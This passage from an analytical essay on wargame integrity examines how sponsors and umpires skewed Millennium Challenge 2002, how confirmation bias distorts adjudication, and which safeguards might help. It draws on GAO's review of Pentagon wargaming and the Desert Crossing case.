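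Kernan's verdicts cast doubt on the claim of success. In *Setting the Mark* (2002), Grover Myers, an analyst at the command, wrote that the main hypothesis was that the forces of 2007 could conduct rapid decisive operations against a determined enemy if an improved headquarters had a net assessment and used effects-based operations. By Kernan's account, two of those three elements were not ready. Myers nevertheless wrote that most participants judged the exercise a success in determining whether such operations were possible within the decade, though he acknowledged that the forces could not yet conduct them on the desired scale.

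The command's final report contains the third verdict. In its opening summary, which the Hoover Institution has put online, the command called the exercise a "major milestone" and the most realistic assessment of the concepts so far. Yet in a passage that Zenko quotes, the command acknowledged that it had limited Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted". The scripting ensured Blue's victory and set up the next phase, the operations after the fighting. The command also conceded that the changing rules had caused confusion and might have given Blue an advantage.

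This admission is hard to reconcile with what officials said in 2002. Kernan told reporters, "We did not preconceive anything." His deputy, Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, denied that anyone had cooked the books, and General Pace said he absolutely believed the exercise was not rigged. They may have meant that nobody had fixed the outcome before play began, which is compatible with the record. Van Riper himself said only that the result was preordained by 31 July at the latest. But the controllers did settle the outcome during play, which undermines the results even if they had not planned it.

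### What a scripted exercise can show

The command argued that an experiment needs constraints. Kernan said that an exercise measures trained forces against established doctrine, while an experiment tests a hypothesis about the future. Both have to work within the time, troops and equipment available. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* quotes Mayer as saying, "In anything this size, certain things are scripted." Kernan added that Van Riper had not wanted to see the control group's information and so did not know about some of the deadlines. But Kernan conceded that much of the criticism was valid from Red's point of view, and he wished he had never used the words "free play".

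Cash thought that Van Riper had confused an opposing force with a red team, which attacks a concept from its first draft onwards. At the Army's National Training Center, which Cash had commanded, the leader of the opposing force also had to create particular conditions for the units in training. Millennium Challenge had separate red teams. On this view, the command had other ways to attack its concepts and could reasonably ask Van Riper to play a part.

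Scripted fighting is a respectable way to run a training event, but it leaves open what the command could conclude from this one. According to the command's analysis plan, which Van Riper quotes, success meant "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of rapid decisive operations, but not rejection. Such a plan suits the development of an idea the command has already decided to pursue, but is much less suitable for deciding whether the idea works.

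The communications tools had the best claim to success. While flying from Norfolk to the command ship Coronado, Blue's commander stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders and lost contact for only about 15 minutes. The system had cost about $500,000, and its performance did not depend on whether Red was free to fire its missiles. The test was still an easy one, because the command had given every participant the same hardware and software. Kernan admitted that connecting the services' existing systems would take further work.

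A scripted exercise can also support some conclusions about staff procedures. The standing headquarters team had helped a replacement corps prepare in less than two weeks, before Red made a move. Kernan said openly that the controllers had forced Blue into one risky raid to see how quickly its commanders could gather intelligence, decide and pass on orders. The raid's success was secondary. This is a sensible use of scripting, as long as nobody later counts the raid as a victory.

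Effects-based operations needed a different kind of test because the concept was meant to influence what Myers called a "complex, adaptive enemy" and prevent it from adapting in unwanted ways. *X. Did MC 02 validate anything, or was Van Riper right?* (2006), a later entry by the blogger who reviewed the official explanations, objects that controllers who write the enemy's reactions are testing their own expectations. It concludes that the exercise could not have tested the concept adequately.

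Red saw few attempts to influence it. It received two simple propaganda messages on 1 August. On 5 August Blue dropped radios to the troops on the islands, but no message followed. Controllers told Van Riper afterwards that Blue had carried out many information operations, but for some reason the material had never reached Red. Kernan said such measures take time to work, so the experimenters sometimes had to assume their effects.

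Blue's failures are more informative than its successes because the scripting mostly helped Blue. Its sensors could not find Red's commander, and it could not gather enough strength against the islands. Faulty models may explain both failures, but these were still the problems to investigate, since they appeared even after the controllers had weakened Red's defences.

### The records

The evidence for judging these claims came out slowly. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders at the command and, according to Zenko, never received a response. He also e-mailed colleagues because he feared the command would again use his name to support a concept that had failed. The e-mail leaked, and the Army Times published his charges on 16 August 2002. A month later, reporters asked Kernan to release the full critique, which Van Riper had classified as secret. Kernan thought much of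 it could be released but said he first had to brief the defence secretary.

The command's final report became public about ten years after the exercise. Jones dates its release to 2012. Zenko gives 2010 in one place but a ten-year delay in another, which fits Jones's date. The delay also hurt the command. The former staff member on the Fabius Maximus page argued in 2008 that the command had restricted its findings and so left journalists to rely on Van Riper and the Army Times.

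Van Riper's critique took much longer to be released. Jones asked for it in 2013, and five government bodies, including the CIA and the Army, reviewed it. Its declassification stamp is dated 11 April 2024. The final report had already disclosed that the ending was scripted, but the critique added the dates, the controllers' messages and the history of the raid. Parts of the critique remain secret, and Jones has appealed.

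## How sponsors bend wargames, and what protects them

Ugaki, as chief umpire, judged his own admiral's plan, and Kernan's command assessed concepts it was developing itself. Such arrangements are common. An organisation usually pays for a wargame because it already has a plan, and by then its leaders tend to have an opinion of it. Money was also at stake in 2002. According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, the administration believed that speed and good information could replace large ground forces, and on a fixed budget, better equipment for each soldier would mean fewer soldiers.

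In *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (2014), Downes-Martin, a research professor at the US Naval War College, warns game directors about interference from their own superiors, the leading players and the sponsor. Downes-Martin borrows a test from the study of scientific fraud. In nearly all cases, the culprits thought they already knew the answer, felt pressure on their careers, and worked in a field where nobody expects an individual experiment to repeat exactly. An important wargame can easily meet all three conditions.

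### From the question to the report

A sponsor can settle much of a wargame's result by choosing the question, because asking how a concept would win leads to a different game from asking whether it would. In *Wargame Pathologies*, a catalogue of the ways professional wargames fail, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) describe a useful symptom of a predetermined outcome: the game breaks when somebody plays to win. They accept that a game may be run to demonstrate a concept, as long as this is a stated objective and the analysis treats it as one.

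The question can also be wrong by accident. A sponsor's staff once told Downes-Martin the sponsor's top priority and saw no need for the two to meet. He insisted, and the sponsor flatly contradicted the staff.

A game's scenario can supply the conditions that a favoured idea needs to succeed. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, describes a Naval War College game of 2000 in which Blue's commanders had to act very quickly to avoid catastrophic casualties. A few experts in the control group played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them for fast decisions. Blue could therefore strike first, and it won a smashing victory. The college's report praised the speed that computer networks had given Blue's commanders. Rubel, who observed the game and later headed the college's wargaming department, thought the play of the national leadership was too unrealistic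 to support that conclusion.

Sponsors can also bend a game through their choice of forces. In Millennium Challenge, according to Zenko, Red was limited to what an adversary might own in 2007. Blue used equipment that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after that, including an airborne laser.

Sponsors also influence who plays. Rubel describes a military organisation that combined findings from many games by giving more weight to frequent comments. Because the same senior experts attended game after game, one person's opinion could count several times. Senior players can also damage a game without prompting from the sponsor. Downes-Martin watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game while playing in it, which spoiled the results for the four-star officer who had ordered it.

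Limiting Red's moves affects who wins and, less obviously, how Red plays. Rubel warns that players who meet too many restrictions may become cynical and stop trying. Even the moves the control group allows are then poor evidence of what a determined enemy would do.

What a wargame can show depends heavily on whether its umpires reason forwards or backwards. Under rigid rules, the players' moves and the combat tables determine the result, and the game continues from there. In what Rubel calls a freely assessed game, umpires use their judgement and may start from the situation they need for the next phase, then work back to the battle that would have produced it. Rubel considers this legitimate for teaching or for finding gaps in a plan, but such a game cannot show who would win. By Van Riper's account, the control group in 2002 reasoned backwards when it calculated Blue's losses from the minimum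 number of ships Blue needed to continue.

Sponsors have a last opportunity to bend a game when its report is written. Weuve and colleagues list "declaring victory", or announcing that a game validated a concept, among the failures of analysis. They also warn about changes that the controllers never write down. Senior readers can seldom detect these, just as readers of the 2002 records could not have known that the controllers had supplied the intelligence for a raid credited to Blue's new method.

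### Rigging and confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the habit of examining unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. Even a conscientious umpire can have it and, unlike someone who rigs a game, may not realize that an honest game might have ended differently. Downes-Martin (2009), in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, made the general point that military officers have the same psychological biases as other people, and that these affect the design, play and analysis of games.

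In an essay that Weuve and colleagues include as an appendix, Rubel recalls a large student game in which a computer model helped to decide the battles. The officers commanding Blue's aircraft kept complaining about their results. The staff investigated and found that the model gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night, a figure nobody had updated since before night-vision equipment. The staff were right to object to it, but they found the error because it hurt Blue. If the model had made Blue's aircraft too strong at night, their commanders would have had little reason to complain.

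Suppose a game produces five good results for Blue and five bad ones, and one result of each kind is a mistake. If the umpires check all ten, they correct both mistakes and the score stays at five to five. If they check only the bad results, the score becomes six to four in Blue's favor, even though their only correction was right.

Rubel thinks the Japanese umpires were justified in rejecting the nine hits as a freak result. He compares it with a student game in which a small Red force badly damaged a larger fleet through five lucky rolls in a row, at odds of roughly three in ten thousand. But even if Ugaki's ruling was sound, it added to a bias if the umpires did not examine their own side's luck as closely. Rubel is more critical of how the planners handled the question about American carriers on the flank. He calls such findings "whispers" because they are easy to ignore when they are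 subtle or threatening, and he suggests that the planners ignored this one because they had no time to start again.

Outsiders usually cannot tell rigging from bias, because both leave a series of corrections that favour one side. They can discount the result without knowing the motive, but the motive matters more for prevention. Outside supervision may deter a cheat, but an honest umpire with a bias needs a procedure that tests welcome results as strictly as unwelcome ones.

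### How much an overridden win is worth

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a commander is 50% confident that a plan is good. A good plan wins 80% of free games, and a bad plan wins 30%. Out of 100 good plans and 100 bad ones, 80 good and 30 bad will win. So 80 of the 110 winning plans are good, and a win should raise the commander's confidence to about 73%.

Now suppose the control group overrides half of all losses and reports them as wins. The good plans had 20 losses, so 10 more appear to win, for a total of 90. The bad plans had 70 losses, so 35 more appear to win, for a total of 65. Of the 155 reported wins, 90, or about 58%, come from good plans. If the control group overrides every loss, all 200 plans appear to win and the commander learns nothing from a win.

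| Losses overridden | Good plans reported as winning | Bad plans reported as winning | Confidence after a reported win |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Half | 90% | 65% | 58% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A commander who does not know about the overrides will still feel 73% confident in the plan, and may act on that confidence. But a reported loss is as informative as a loss in free play. With half of the losses overridden, 10 good plans and 35 bad ones are still reported as losing, so confidence should fall to about 22%, the same as in free play.

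The calculation assumes that the control group overrides losses whether or not they were mistakes. If it corrected only real mistakes, and looked for them on both sides, its overrides would make the result better evidence. A reader can judge whether an override corrected a real mistake only if the report gives the original result and the reason for changing it.

### Safeguards and their costs

The easiest protection is a written statement, before play begins, of what the game is for, what the players may not do and what result would count against the plan. Downes-Martin recommends that the director ask the sponsor four questions in person: what they want, why they want it, why they do not already have it, and when they will leave their post. The interview takes about an hour and leads to a paper of one to three pages for the sponsor to sign. Signing also restricts the sponsor, who cannot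 easily claim afterwards that a game with written limits was free play.

Separating the umpire from the plan's owner is harder. Rubel wants a disinterested sponsor or, failing that, disinterested analysts whom nobody can fire for an uncomfortable result. Downes-Martin adds that the sponsor should not control the gaming organisation's money. In the 2004 appendix, Rubel proposed a "wargaming inspector general", whom the Pentagon or Congress would appoint to observe and report on major games. But independent umpires may know less about the plan and have less access to secret information. Hiring a contractor does not remove the pressure, because contractors hope for more work from the same sponsor.

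A log should record every override, with the original result, the reason for the change and the name of whoever asked for it. Downes-Martin saw a senior officer and the sponsor's representative force changes on a major game over the director's objections. Afterwards nobody could relate the information from before the changes to the information from after them. He accepts that a director must obey a direct order to make a change, but the report should say who made it and what it probably did to the findings. Keeping a log takes time that staff may not have. In one game that Rubel describes, the pace so overwhelmed the umpires that Red units stayed on Blue's display after Blue had destroyed them, and Blue's commanders stopped trusting the display. In a large game it may be realistic to log only the changes that affect later play or a main finding.

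Wins and losses need the same scrutiny, and good intentions will not ensure it. The control group could decide beforehand to check every result above a certain size, or a random sample, regardless of which side the result favours. This slows the game down, and the sponsor will lose some victories that would otherwise have gone unquestioned.

Live troops who need to practise a landing can do so in a separate rehearsal. An article in War on the Rocks sets out six rules of wargame design and accuses Joint Forces Command of breaking all of them. The first is never to mix a seminar wargame, an experiment and a real-world exercise, because there will be too many variables to analyse any of them properly. Separating them requires a second event and loses whatever people might have learned by linking the two. When the services are short of troops, they may have to cancel one of the events. After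 the exercise, Kernan told the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that anyone who wanted to repeat it must fund it properly and be willing to cancel it if national priorities changed.

Finally, the sponsor should publish Red's dissent with the report. Secrecy will sometimes force cuts or delay, but the 22 years it took to release Van Riper's critique are hard to justify. Red's commander may also be wrong or self-serving, so the report should include the controllers' reply. Players grow cautious when they expect a wide audience, and Weuve and colleagues note that most professional games promise not to attribute remarks to individuals for this reason. A signed statement from Red's commander would not break that promise if it named no one else.

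### The case against strict free play

The most practical objection to free play is that it can waste an expensive event. Rubel concedes that players' time is valuable and that almost every military game must end on a fixed date. Directors therefore skip ahead to the phase they need, assuming decisions that the players never made. Rubel argues that finishing on schedule does not make bad results useful. He proposes planning a year's games together, so that some would stop before meeting all their objectives and later games would continue from there. The organisation would get through fewer questions but could trust the answers more.

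The safeguards still allow a reset after an early defeat, as long as the report treats the play after the reset as a new game with a new starting position.

Free play can also reward a player for beating the model instead of the enemy. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played the computer game NAVTAG with his radars switched off. When missiles were on their way, the computer changed from two-minute turns to 30-second turns. The officer watched for the change, then switched on his radars and shot at the missiles. Players learn nothing about defending a ship from this trick, and an umpire should stop it.

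Any move that embarrasses Blue can be mistaken for a trick of this sort. A reasonable test is whether the move would work outside the model, as sending orders by courier would. If a move fails the test, as watching the computer's clock does, the umpire can repair the flaw in the model, log the change and let the player try again. The umpire must apply the same test to Blue's moves, because people are less likely to complain about a flaw that helps Blue.

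### Current practice

*Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of Pentagon wargaming by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that these pressures persist. Officials, research centres and contractors all told GAO that wargames are to some degree open to bias, including designs that lead to a foregone conclusion. Staff at one military command wondered whether an aerospace contractor was using a game it ran to promote systems it sold.

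The Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory told GAO that their gaming staff can resist sponsors because they are outside the sponsors' chain of command. Federally funded research centres can refuse work that would compromise their objectivity. Other gaming teams inside the Pentagon may have less independence. Several organisations also struggled to find qualified people to play the adversary.

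Officials also told GAO that no single wargame should justify a major decision. The calculation above supports this, since even an honest win left the commander with more than a one-in-four chance of having a bad plan. But comparing games is difficult, because most organisations need not contribute to the Pentagon's central repository for wargame reports, and some wargaming officials did not know it existed. The Marine Corps has done more than most to share its results, with a plan to publish unclassified versions of its main wargame reports within 90 days.

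GAO's figures also weaken the argument from cost, at least for ordinary games. Most grants from the Pentagon's wargaming fund were between $200,000 and $500,000, a tiny fraction of what Millennium Challenge cost, so few sponsors today would lose as much as Kernan would have by letting a game end badly.

The Pentagon agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations but has been slow to act on them. GAO lists three as complete, after the Navy, the Air Force and the Space Force set standards for the training or qualifications of their wargaming staff. Seven are still open, including one to assess the organisations that run the Pentagon's wargames and the risks of relying on them. The National Defense University was to do the assessment, but as of December 2025 the Pentagon had not updated GAO on it. One of the ten recommendations calls for common standards for reporting wargame data, but none would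 specifically require a log of overrides or the publication of Red's dissent.

Better computer models might seem a way around the biased umpire. In November 2026, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk reported in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* on Global 21, the largest wargame in the Naval War College's history. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days, in support of the commander of the US Pacific Fleet. Detailed simulations helped decide whether forces could find and track some of the ships at sea.

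Adjudication with the simulations still involved human judgement. The simulations needed decisions as they ran, so a few players served as watch officers and made tactical choices for the commanders. As games use more models, staff also have to check the output and resolve unexpected results before the players see them. Confirmation bias could enter at this point, because a result that hurts the favoured plan is more likely to seem unexpected. Compton and colleagues also warn that designers may start to fit the game to the technology, for example by matching the length of a turn to the time a model needs.

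The new tools could still make some safeguards easier to apply. The simulation software stores information for later analysis, which could be the basis for an override log. The team also tested an AI system that looked for key findings during the game. They kept its findings separate from the human analysts' and then compared the two. This second reading could catch a result that the analysts would rather overlook, though the team found that AI tools can have trouble recognising which player decisions matter.

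### Desert Crossing

An honest result is of little use if the planners ignore it. In 1999 US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, held Desert Crossing under General Anthony Zinni to consider what might follow the fall of Saddam Hussein. According to the Hoover Institution, more than 70 people from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and other bodies discussed a draft plan. Rubel would probably call this a seminar, not a wargame, since it seems to have produced opinions instead of moves and results.

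The findings were still bleak. *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) summarises the declassified report, which warned that rival forces might compete for power and that Iraq might split along religious or ethnic lines. Restoring order might not be enough if the new government looked weak or subservient to outsiders. Zinni's own plan called for 400,000 troops, 240,000 more than Rumsfeld approved for the invasion in 2003.

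These findings went unused, although nobody altered them. Zinni said that when war seemed likely he urged his old command to look at Desert Crossing again, and that the staff had never heard of it. Air Force General Victor Renuart said instead that the planners considered the conclusions but rejected them because they called for three armoured divisions and the planners wanted one.

The planners could have had fair reasons for doubt. *Desert Crossing* (2007), a post on a wargaming blog, points out that the scenario mostly concerned upheavals inside Iraq that might draw the United States in, not the kind of invasion that took place. The post credits the event with identifying problems, not with predicting the war. It also suggests that the findings were so easy to lose because much of a game's value stays with the people who took part, and most of the participants in this one came from outside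 the command.

Rubel advises that the head of the sponsoring organisation should receive the results in person, before the staff can soften them. Zinni had led the event himself, but he retired in 2000, and his command had a new commander when it planned the invasion.
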